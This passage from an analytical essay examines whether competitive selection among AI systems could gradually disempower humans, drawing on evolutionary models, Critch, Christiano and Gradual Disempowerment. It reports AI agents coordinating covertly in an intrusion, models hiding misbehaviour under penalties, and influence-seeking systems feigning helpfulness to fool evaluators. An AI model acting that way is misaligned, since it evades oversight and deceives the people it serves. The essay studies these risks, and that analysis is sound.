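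The calculations differ partly because they time changes in different quantities. The first tracks the ratio between two extreme types, which can fall a long way before the population's makeup changes noticeably. If fully aligned systems outnumber fully self-directed ones by 1,000 to 1, a 13-fold fall in the ratio still leaves them ahead by about 77 to 1. The other cases track the average of a population with up to 101 types, in which earlier selection under human control had made the eventual winners rare.

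The other reason is that the growth advantage in the first calculation never shrinks. In the three slower cases, people still favour aligned systems when they repair AI, which offsets part of the cost of aligned behaviour, so the fittest type is only partly aligned. Types close to it are almost as fit. In the example with a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.05, a lineage with an aligned share of 0.40 outgrows a fully aligned one by about 1.2% per generation on average. It outgrows a lineage with a share of 0.50 by only about 0.055%, and at that rate it would need more than 4,000 generations to become ten times as common.

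So the objection that selection is slow holds for fine adjustments but is much weaker for traits that steadily help or hurt a system. Suppose asking for human approval makes an AI system 5% less attractive in every generation, and no customer or regulator rewards it for asking. It is then in a similar position to the fully aligned systems in the 13-fold case. If some buyers reward asking, or if accidents periodically wipe out systems that don't ask, the population may settle at a mixture of systems that ask and systems that don't, though this may take centuries.

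The slow cases also weaken the result of the simulation in which humans prevailed 52% of the time. The simulation assumes that every AI instance always has the best possible aligned share for current conditions, adjusting at once when they change. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real adjustment takes time and could alter the outcome. Slow selection might help people by preserving aligned behaviour after it stops being advantageous, or hurt them by delaying its return.

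The larger problem is that nobody has good measurements to put into the model. Lo and Zhao say that the parameters remain difficult to estimate, and they have no record of comparable failures from which to estimate the probability of a shock. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model, derive several of the mathematical results and prepare drafts, which they then reviewed and edited. The formula for the selected share is easy to verify by hand, but the theorems about long-run population growth are harder to verify and would benefit from an independent check. Even if every proof is correct, the model shows only what would follow from certain conditions, and the years it implies depend on inputs that are still guesses.

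### How learning and design shorten the wait

Selection can only multiply what already exists, so a variant that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs many generations to become common. But engineers who see that a feature sells can add it to every copy of their product in the next release.

Lo and Zhao (2026) tried to measure the difference in a companion preprint, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, individuals take one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the state reproduce. The best lineage divides its members between the actions in the same proportion as the states occur. The researchers changed the probability of one state from 40% to 60% and assumed that only 1 individual in 10,000 was already suited to the new conditions. They then counted how many generations the population took to recover 99% of the growth it was losing.

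With selection alone, recovery took about 145 generations on average. The suited lineage had a growth advantage of about 8%, so by the speed rule it needed around 114 generations to catch up with the unsuited one. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty, and it is longer when the suited lineage starts out rarer. When the unsuited lineage also learned, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing the improvement on, recovery took 22 generations. When it also generated a modified variant of itself before learning, recovery took 6.2 generations, or 3.9 with ten variants to choose from. At three months per generation, 145 generations are 36 years and 6.2 generations are about a year and a half.

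The ranking depends on two assumptions. With these inputs, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes at least 7.8% of the gap in each generation, and the researchers set it at 10%. They also assumed that every attempt at improvement goes in the right direction, but real engineers sometimes make products worse. The comparison is still a good reason not to infer slow change from slow selection, since the rarity of the best variant has little effect on a population that learns.

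Lo and Zhao also ran the companion model with its search aimed at the wrong target. The lineage improved just as quickly by its own test, but it settled on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only got it there sooner. Selection could still correct the population, because the lineage suited to the environment eventually outgrew the mistaken one, although this was slow when the error was small. In this model, though, the "correct" behaviour is whatever reproduces best in the actual environment. If the market rewards AI that takes decisions away from people, selection will work against any developer whose test favours leaving decisions with them.

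### Copying between lineages

Imitation between firms can also spread a practice faster than selection does, without any firm having to fail. If 1 firm in 1,000 lets its AI pay invoices without a signature, and each firm that does so inspires one imitator per generation, the practice reaches half of all firms in about nine generations, compared with 17 for a 50% growth advantage.

Data on capability give a rough idea of how quickly developers catch up with each other. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into an index. Since January 2026, the best models with openly published parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on this index. This suggests that a capability in one lineage usually appears in others before long, though the gap doesn't show how much the developers of open models copied and how much they discovered themselves.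 Habits such as asking for fewer approvals may spread faster, because a firm can copy them by changing a setting.

### How long an AI generation lasts

Lo and Zhao estimate that an AI generation lasts between three months and a year. Release dates suggest that even three months may be too long for the most frequently updated lineages. According to Epoch AI's list of models, Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus, from 4 to 4.8, between 22 May 2025 and 28 May 2026. The average interval was 74 days, and the last was 42 days. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in 259 days, releasing a new main version about every nine weeks.

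A release doesn't make the previous version disappear, however. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, cites trackers which report that the time from a model's launch to its shutdown has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Scientists keep models for longer. According to *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), a frontier model stays relevant to research for one to two years, and that period is getting shorter too. The choice of clock changes the answer to the speed objection by a factor of more than 70:

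| Length of a generation | Time to draw level from 1 in 1,000, with a 5% advantage | The same, with a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One week (a frequently edited prompt) | 2.7 years | 4 months |
| 74 days (between Claude Opus releases) | 29 years | 3.5 years |
| 9 months (a model's life before shutdown) | 106 years | 13 years |
| 18 months (a model's life in research) | 212 years | 26 years |

The one-week figure is an assumption about deployments, and the others come from the dates and lifetimes above. None of these figures measures how much one variant outgrows another.

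Rapid turnover can even weaken selection. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's data that the lead in the capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. An advantage that lasts seven weeks can't compound for 142 generations, so no model family steadily crowds out the rest. But a trait shared by every leading family could keep its advantage even as the leaders change.

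In Kim's main results, much of the replacement happens within one company's line of models. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Among the changes that named a new model, around 70% stayed with the company that had retired the old one, typically by moving to the successor it recommended. Another 16% added a second provider, and only 8% switched providers. Applications that broke because of the retirement were no more likely to leave their provider.

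So an AI system can have short generations while users rarely choose between lineages. In the terms of the Price equation, most of the change when a model retires is within a lineage. The developer decides that change, and it reaches most existing users whether or not they would have chosen it. The data cover open-source applications that already depended on a provider and leave out new customers, whose first choice may matter more. But they are evidence against treating every release as a new contest in which the fitter lineage takes a large share from its rivals.

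### Whether designed change is still blind

Everything that could make change fast enough to worry about also involves more human judgement. Engineers design the variants, managers decide which practices to imitate, and developers decide when to replace a model and with what. Someone could reasonably object that these faster processes are no longer blind selection, so they can't show that blind selection alone would be fast enough.

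But blind selection requires only that nobody aims at the overall result, so the variants themselves can be deliberate. An engineer who removes an approval step because customers find it annoying has a purpose, but isn't aiming for an economy in which people approve very little. If thousands of engineers do the same for similar reasons, the overall result is still blind in the sense the moderate reading requires.

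It is less clear whether the loss of approval steps is due to selection. Systems with fewer steps may win contracts while others disappear, which is selection, or every developer may remove the steps at once, which is change within lineages. Most real cases probably lie in between, with developers copying what won last year's contracts. Past selection then determines what they copy, and deliberate design makes the change fast. Selection is influencing developers if they would restore the steps once leaving them out no longer helped win contracts, but not if they would leave them out anyway because they believe in autonomous machines or find the steps inelegant.

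The same distinction applies, up to a point, to AI systems that choose their own improvements. A system that tries many variants of itself and keeps whichever scores best on a sales target isn't aiming to control society, any more than the engineer is. The mixed reading applies only if the system starts choosing variants because they will be harder for people to replace.

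## Judging whether influence can add up without coordination

A trait can spread through every office in a country without putting anything in charge of that country. People who seize power usually work together, as when officers agree on the night of a coup or members of a revolutionary party follow a shared programme. Selected variants, by contrast, succeed at one another's expense, and a thousand AI-run firms undercutting each other for customers don't look much like a group seizing power.

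People could lose the ability to steer the economy without anyone else gaining it, much as drivers in a traffic jam lose control of when they will arrive although none of them controls the jam. But a traffic jam clears by itself. For blind selection alone to produce catastrophic AI influence, the loss of control would have to add up over many separate decisions and then be impossible to undo.

### Half of the economy in 27 years

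Suppose AI-run firms produce 5% of a country's output. Their output grows by 15% a year and everyone else's by 3%. The ratio of AI-run to other output starts at 1 to 19 and grows each year by a factor of 1.15 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.117. The two are equal when the ratio has grown 19-fold, which takes

log(19) ÷ log(1.15 ÷ 1.03) = 2.944 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 27 years

The AI-run firms reach 90% of output after about 47 years. They need no contact with each other for this to happen, and each could treat all the others as competitors.

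Nobody has to get poorer either. Over the 27 years, the output of the human-run firms more than doubles, while that of the AI-run firms grows about 43-fold. Someone who looked only at the human-run firms would see steady growth.

These growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the AI-run firms grew 5% a year instead of 15%, they would need about 153 years to reach half. A large advantage might also shrink as other firms copied whatever produced it, although a firm that copied its rival's AI manager would become AI-run too.

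A more serious problem is that AIs can account for a share of output without having control. If people own the AI-run firms, they receive the profits and can sell a firm or replace its manager. Voters can elect a government that taxes or bans such firms.

So the example doesn't explain what would prevent owners and voters from using their rights, and from recovering them later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority, but no longer have any effective influence.

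The missing step also does not have to resemble a coup. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three mechanisms that Bales proposed in 2024. Only the first, domination, seems to need a plan. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get things worth having. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

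### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offered one version of the missing step in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explains it in terms of roles. To understand such a process, it helps more to know whether a market has monopolies, regulators and unions than what any particular firm does.

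Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Technology companies start selling software that analyzes a company's cash flow and communications and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind, while the most automated ones negotiate faster and so trade more and more with each other. Eventually they form a network of mines, builders, utilities and robotic factories that can run without outside input. One of these companies produces software that improves the management software, and within a few years machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

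So far, the story is the 27-year example with more detail, but it goes on to describe how people lose control of the companies. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove the kind of harm to consumers that antitrust law recognizes. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer have to please people, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

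Critch then varies the story to show how little the details matter. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments find they couldn't achieve one without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

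In all these versions, competitive pressure keeps the process moving in the same direction. A firm that slows down to consult people loses business to one that doesn't, so the slower way of working becomes rarer. This closely matches the moderate reading of the claim. The civil war version is the most useful because it explains what could stop a shutdown without any resistance from AI. Millions of people would oppose the shutdown because they would lose their food and electricity.

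The ending is weaker because Critch doesn't explain who arranges the facilities' defences. If they consist of locks, security guards and lawyers, the story can still fit the moderate reading. But he also describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from training. If AI managers with such objectives fortify factories to keep people out, they are planning, and the story fits the mixed reading instead.

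### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave a broader account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. If machines become better or cheaper than people in almost every role, that dependence disappears, even if no AI seeks power and AI capabilities improve only gradually.

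Firms currently need workers, who can strike or resign and who spend their wages on things they want. If AI does most of the work and makes most business decisions, people lose influence over what the economy produces. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers have practical reasons to keep people reasonably content. A state funded by taxes from AI firms and staffed by AI has fewer such reasons. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the political end point of this scenario as an effective bureaucracy with no mechanisms for democratic participation. Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. If AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, ideas that serve human interests less well can spread, and some content may exploit human weaknesses.

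People usually correct a failure in one of these systems by applying pressure from another, which doesn't work well if they are losing influence in all of them. Workers whose wages fall might turn to the state, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Voters might demand reform, but they would learn about the problem from media that AI has shaped, and AI firms would have plenty of money for lobbying.

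People may also lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift from those values while people still put their names to it.

The argument about the state relies less on selection than Critch's story does, because states disappear far less often than firms fail. A government that replaces its clerks to save money is changing itself rather than outcompeting other governments, which in the Price equation is change within a lineage. The argument also assumes that states listen to people mainly because they need them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil became a major source of public revenue. Laws and habits can therefore outlast some of the dependence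 that may have helped to create them, though Norway never stopped needing workers, soldiers and officials.

### Where influence-seeking AIs come in

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). The scenario in the first half of the essay doesn't require an AI that wants influence. Christiano argues that machine learning will help people far more with goals they can measure than with goals they can't. Trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and discouraging complaints may be easier for a system that learns from the reports.

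Christiano's example of investors supplies the step missing from the 27-year example. The investors own shares in increasingly profitable corporations and sometimes try to use their profits to affect the world. Eventually the advisers around them manipulate them into believing they have succeeded, so they lose control while still owning their property. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but society becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning. Fixing the problems then also depends on trial and error, guided by other easily measured targets.

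Selection plays only a modest part in this half. Trial and error does select strategies that score well, but it can do so inside a single company. A police AI with no competitors could still learn to suppress complaints. Competition among firms or states matters mainly because it discourages people from fixing the problem. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

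The second half, which fits the mixed reading, introduces AIs that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of policies (ways a system could respond to its circumstances) and keeps those that perform well. A policy that seeks influence may perform well because good performance is a way to gain influence. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an AI that seeks influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies.

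Even these planners don't need to coordinate. Christiano imagines a war, natural disaster or cyberattack that leaves society unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. AIs that had behaved well to gain influence would then have less reason to continue. They could all change their behaviour within days without communicating, as depositors can in a bank run.

### Whether aligned assistants would spoil the story

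Christiano did not accept Critch's story, even though it resembles the first half of his own. In the discussion beneath Critch's essay, he asked why the shareholders do so badly, since competition explains why firms produce so much but not why people stop receiving the benefits. An automated firm whose AI wanted what its owners wanted could join the same network, produce just as efficiently, and use the proceeds as the owners wished. If the economy were heading for disaster, its AI chief executive could explain this to the board. If food or oxygen ran short, AIs that worked for people would try to secure more.

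Critch answered that the boards would already have given up those conversations with their AI chief executives. In his scenario, the AI consults its board regularly at first. But the meetings slow the company down and rival boards have already given theirs up, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without consulting it, perhaps against the AI's advice. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board actually wants is simply misaligned, and that preventing this is a central purpose of alignment research.

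Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas one stays at one. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to alignment only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, which is the point in dispute.

They also disagreed about how much a competitor loses by keeping human values. Christiano compared an average investor who saves 99% of income with someone who saves 95% and spends the rest on other things. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second person's share would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is only about 31%. Either way, someone who spends money on a good life isn't eliminated and ends up far richer than at the start.

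The example is persuasive about spending but less so about supervision. Spending uses some of the proceeds, whereas human approval can delay every decision that generates them. If a firm waits a day for a signature while its rivals act in seconds, it may lose the whole contract. Nobody knows how large the losses from such delays would be, but they probably vary a lot between a trading desk and a hospital.

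Christiano asked why groups that only maximize power would outcompete groups that care about human flourishing and also invest. Critch replied that the second kind would often copy or fund the processes of the first. He argued that those processes could coordinate because they shared a goal, and that their culture would have an incentive to trick the others. Christiano doubted that they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gives its methods to a Chinese one does worse than a manufacturer that sells them. Critch's reply also relies on coordination and deception, which his story was not supposed to need.

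Christiano is more convincing about extinction, which is hard to explain if the AIs still act for their owners. Critch's account of the boards is more plausible. An honest assistant can warn a board that it is entering a trap, but the board may still be unable to escape it on its own without ruining the company. The assistant might recommend new laws or an agreement among all the firms, but one board can't impose either. On the moderate reading, then, the humans need a joint plan, rather than the AIs.

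David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if researchers solve alignment. This is plausible if "solved" means that each AI obeys its own user. Some of Critch's other readers pointed out that it is harder to believe if the AIs also help their users cooperate.

### Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment*

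*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that catastrophes of this kind are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In 2021, Critch guessed instead that a gradual loss of control was more likely than a takeover by a single power. He gave at least a 10% chance this century to a race in which two or more cultures gradually relax their control of technology until humanity dies out, and at most about 3% to a takeover. None of these guesses comes from a model or a data set, so the disagreement mostly shows how little evidence there is.

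*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. This is a good objection to counting every delegated decision as a loss. A patient who follows a doctor's advice hasn't been disempowered, because she can change doctors. But if people could never take the decisions back, they would be disempowered by the definition used here, however wise the AI was. It also matters whom the AI obeys. If government AI serves "the state" in general, perhaps no person has real power over it, but if it serves the president personally, one person may have far too much.

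Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the public as passive. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, he says, while real societies also push back. His examples are the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He also doubts that the United States, China and the European Union, with their different institutions, would slide towards the same outcome at the same speed.

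If Jedlička is right, influence doesn't simply add up, because a loss in one area may provoke people to defend themselves in another. But resistance can fail. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc in its defence. His objection makes a smooth decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that people would keep control.

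He also points out that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off any revolution. This is a problem for the claim about blind selection, because if a ruler orders the apparatus to crush a revolt in order to stay in power, the ruler intends to disempower everyone else. To fit the moderate reading, the apparatus would have to stop a revolt as a by-product of routine policing that nobody had designed for that purpose.

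### Rivals, parasites and partners

Another reason for optimism is that competing AIs may check one another, making it less likely that a single AI will dominate. But this protects people only where a rival gains by protecting them. If an AI manager hides things from its owners, another developer could sell them a more candid one, provided the owners can tell the difference. Lo and Zhao's targeting accuracy measures something close to this ability. Where owners can't tell, competition does little, if anything, to protect them.

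Boudry also offers the reassurance that parasites seldom destroy their hosts. Tierra's first parasites fit this pattern, as does AI that can't restore itself in Lo and Zhao's model. In the same model, AI that can restore itself is more dangerous if helpful behaviour falls below the coexistence threshold. Boudry's point is therefore a good argument against extinction as long as AI depends on people.

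It is a much weaker argument about control, as Butler's comparison of future humans to domestic animals suggests. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues use a harsher version of that comparison for their most extreme scenario, in which people live like cattle on an industrial farm.

In a 2025 opinion article in PNAS, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of plants and animals. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) explains that selection would then act on the combination. Selection could therefore favour combinations whose parts work well together.

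Partners that survive only together have less reason to exploit each other, but a merger can still take away a partner's autonomy. According to the press release about the article, distributed by the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions involved such a loss. One of the two microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Its descendants have been enormously successful by the standard of fitness, but they cannot live independently. If humans ended up in that position, the merger itself would disempower them, however stable and productive it was.

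Humans and AI don't yet form such a unit. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization in ways that let selection act on the whole. A person with an AI assistant doesn't meet these conditions, because children don't inherit the assistant along with its habits and its place in the parent's life. A family firm that passed both its human managers and its AI from one generation to the next would come closer. Rainey and Hochberg expect the outcome to depend on how societies govern the integration of AI, so they are proposing a possibility to watch for, not predicting that people will lose their autonomy.

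### Seven hundred agents that did coordinate

The objection about coordination assumes that AIs are unlikely to act together. That is harder to take for granted after July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board.

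The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without being told to. It isn't evidence for blind selection, because the agents that joined didn't become more common by leaving more copies than those that stayed out. They communicated and pursued a purpose, which METR thought was mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. Earlier rounds of training may have favoured an interest in scoring, as selection in Avida favoured programs that behaved differently under test, but we can't tell from the intrusion whether that happened.

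If anything, the incident supports a rival explanation of how people might lose control, in which AIs plan together. It doesn't show that such AIs would succeed, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training. The agents also belonged to one company and took part in the same evaluation. Agents working for competing firms and instructed to win customers from each other might have much less reason to cooperate.

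## Judging whether people who plan ahead could stop it

After the Hugging Face intrusion, people at OpenAI investigated what their agents had done, decided it was unacceptable and paused some of the company's training. Blind selection can't make that kind of decision, because it favors whatever leaves more copies now, even if the result is ruinous in ten years. People can accept a loss this year to avoid a larger one later. If AI systems that take decisions away from humans begin to outcompete others, people can notice, work out where the trend is heading and change what gets copied. On the moderate reading, they wouldn't need new powers to do this, because the trend consists of choices people are already making.

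In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expresses this optimism in general terms. He says that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

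Foresight belongs to individuals, and each of them controls only a small part of what gets copied. A farmer can see perfectly well that a weedkiller is losing its power and still have to spray this year's crop. So foresight stops a harmful trend only if people meet four requirements while the trend is still reversible:

1. Somebody notices it, which is easy if it causes crashes and hard if it consists of managers signing fewer approvals.
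2. Enough of those who can act agree that it is harmful, even though many of them may profit from it.
3. They can bear the cost of acting, including whatever they lose to rivals who don't act.
4. Their action doesn't favour something worse, as a careless cull favours the animals that hide best.

### Planners against bacteria and weeds

People have long tried to counter blind selection in other species. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that people who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. Hardly anyone has since disputed that resistance is harmful. Yet the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played a part in 4.71 million. It projected 39 million direct deaths between 2025 and 2050.

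People met the first two requirements almost at once but failed the third. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic just in case may help the patient, while the harm falls on strangers years later. In 2024, nearly 80 years after Fleming's warning, the members of the United Nations set a non-binding target of cutting deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030. Planners have had some success, though. According to the same project, deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, mainly because fewer children caught serious infections.

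Some experts didn't expect weeds to evolve resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate. From 1996, American farmers could spray glyphosate over crops that Monsanto had engineered to survive it. The following year, Monsanto scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance in the field, although researchers in Australia had already reported a resistant ryegrass. More than 270 species of weed now resist at least one herbicide, according to the international database of resistant weeds. A farmer who rotates herbicides and ploughs more often pays for it every year, and resistant seed may still blow in from neighbouring farms.

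Weeding by hand can fail too. Chinese rice growers pulled up the barnyard grass they could tell apart from rice, and the plants they missed set seed. By about a thousand years ago, the grass had evolved a form whose seedlings look like rice. The farmers noticed the weed, agreed that it was harmful and had the means to act, but their weeding selected for plants that were harder to find.

### Two diseases that planners eradicated

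Smallpox still infected at least 10 million people a year when the World Health Organization began its final campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In 2011, governments and veterinary bodies declared the eradication of rinderpest, a virus that had killed cattle for centuries and caused famine among the people who depended on them.

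These viruses were also products of blind selection, so people can sometimes stop what it produces. But the viruses were unusually good targets. Smallpox produced an unmistakable rash, had no animal host, and was so plainly harmful that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against it during the Cold War. The vaccine was cheap and protected the person who received it, so people didn't have to sacrifice anything for strangers.

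The smallpox campaign also met the fourth requirement, because no strain evolved that could escape the vaccine. The biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read have explained why vaccines seldom provoke resistance while drugs usually do. A vaccine acts before a microbe has multiplied in the body, and it prepares the immune system to attack many parts of the microbe at once, so a single mutation rarely helps the microbe. An antibiotic acts when there are already billions of bacteria, and it often attacks them in only one way. By analogy, several independent checks before an AI system spreads should be harder to evade than one severe penalty afterwards.

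Better organization doesn't explain the difference. The World Health Organization also set out to eradicate malaria, in 1955, and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT. But organization can matter where the biology is the same. Growers in both the United States and India planted cotton that makes a toxin against the pink bollworm, a moth that attacks cotton. American rules required some ordinary cotton nearby, so that rare resistant moths would mostly mate with susceptible ones. This held off resistance for a decade, and a programme that included mass releases of sterile moths then eradicated the insect from American cotton. In India, few farmers planted the ordinary cotton, and the bollworm evolved resistance.

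AI looks more like antibiotics than smallpox in the ways that matter most here. Nobody wanted smallpox, but people want and pay for the AI systems that spread. A firm that keeps slow human approvals bears the delay itself, while everyone shares the benefit of a society in which people still decide things. Smallpox also caused a visible rash, whereas there is no such obvious sign when a committee starts to approve whatever its software recommends.

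AI planners have one great advantage over epidemiologists, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change every copy in a day. That doesn't work for models whose parameters are public, and the developer may not want to make the change. Eradication is also less final for AI than for diseases, because an engineer can rebuild a banned kind of system from knowledge that is still available.

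### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Lo and Zhao quantify the fourth requirement. In their model, AI populations depend partly on human support, and people penalize the replication of any system they judge to be self-directed. A penalty of 0.3 removes 30% of a system's successors. There are four heritable types. In the example, compliant systems use 10% of their resources to help people, and self-directed systems use none. "Display" systems don't help either, but use 15% to look as if they do, and "escape" systems use 20% to replicate where people can't restrict them. People misjudge compliant and self-directed systems 10% of the time, and never penalize the other two types.

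The table shows how many successors each type leaves per generation, as a fraction of the number a self-directed system would leave if nobody penalized it.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Under the weakest penalty, self-directed systems do best because they lose only 9% of their successors to punishment on average, while they would lose 10% by helping people. Under the harshest penalty, honest systems suffer so much from mistaken punishment that pretending to comply is safer. Genuine compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

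In these formulas, the effect of a penalty depends heavily on how accurately people judge systems. If they misjudge only 5% of systems, the upper limit disappears and even a penalty of 1 is enough to make compliance the better option. If they misjudge 30%, no penalty works, so regulators who are this inaccurate can't make up for it by being stricter. No penalty works either if pretending to help is no harder than helping.

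Lo and Zhao point to a real case of the same kind. When researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This happened through training rather than competition among lineages, but an inspector would face the same problem. The model makes the inspector's job harder than it would really be, because it assumes that display systems always fool the evaluators. An inspector who sometimes caught them would reduce the advantage of pretending and widen the range of useful penalties.

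### What remains after control ends

Lo and Zhao ask what happens if people find the right penalty and nearly all AI becomes helpful, but AI replication later becomes independent of human decisions. If the environment then stays the same, the population moves towards whatever share of helpful behaviour the remaining incentives favour. How well the earlier controls worked affects the starting share and how long the change takes, but not the final share.

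There is an exception, because selection can't multiply a type that no longer exists. If control removes every fully self-directed lineage and nobody creates another, the population can't end up less helpful than its least helpful surviving type. In the model, suppression and eradication have different long-run results, as they do with disease, because a self-directed lineage that survives as one system in a million can still grow back.

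Control could also have failed without anyone knowing. If harsh penalties had favoured display systems, most AI would look helpful only until the penalties ended. Observers would see the change as a mass betrayal, although the systems would have been self-directed all along. The model produces this result without assuming deliberate deception.

This is bad news for a plan to keep AI under strict control for a few decades and then relax it. But the decline can be slow, since it took hundreds of generations in some cases, and people who still had the means could restore control in the meantime. Lo and Zhao conclude that the order of events matters, because helpful systems keep their advantage if people start rewarding them accurately before giving up control, but have to recover from whatever small share they have left if people start later.

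### Whether people will keep noticing

All of this assumes that people stay equally good at judging AI. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey by Microsoft Research's Sico Team of roughly 300 papers, gives reasons to doubt this. It finds that self-improving AI agents achieve their best reported results where an independent test can clearly establish whether they succeeded. Without such a test, improvement slows and can reverse, and the evidence suggests that reliable progress then depends on human judgement, which is scarce and slow.

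The survey also examines nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labour economics, which suggest that using AI in its default form can weaken people's ability to evaluate things independently. Whether this happens depends on the task and on how people interact with the AI, and users often fail to notice it. If the effect extends to the people who choose among AI systems, using AI gradually raises the error rate in Lo and Zhao's example, and a penalty that once favoured honest systems could start to favour pretence.

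Findings about students and workers may not hold for a safety inspector, whose employer could require them to do part of the work unaided. The studies also suggest that the problem is partly fixable, since the design of the interaction affects the result. But people who don't know their judgement has weakened are unlikely to ask for a better design.

Judging AI carefully also takes effort, so people need a reason to do it. In another part of their model, Lo and Zhao treat careful judges as a type within the human population. If everyone benefits equally from better AI, careful judges do worse than people who skip the effort, and careful judgement disappears. If the judges keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful judgement can survive, but only if enough people already practise it. The model doesn't include inspectors paid out of taxes, which many countries already use for food and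 aircraft.

### The brakes that developers used in 2026

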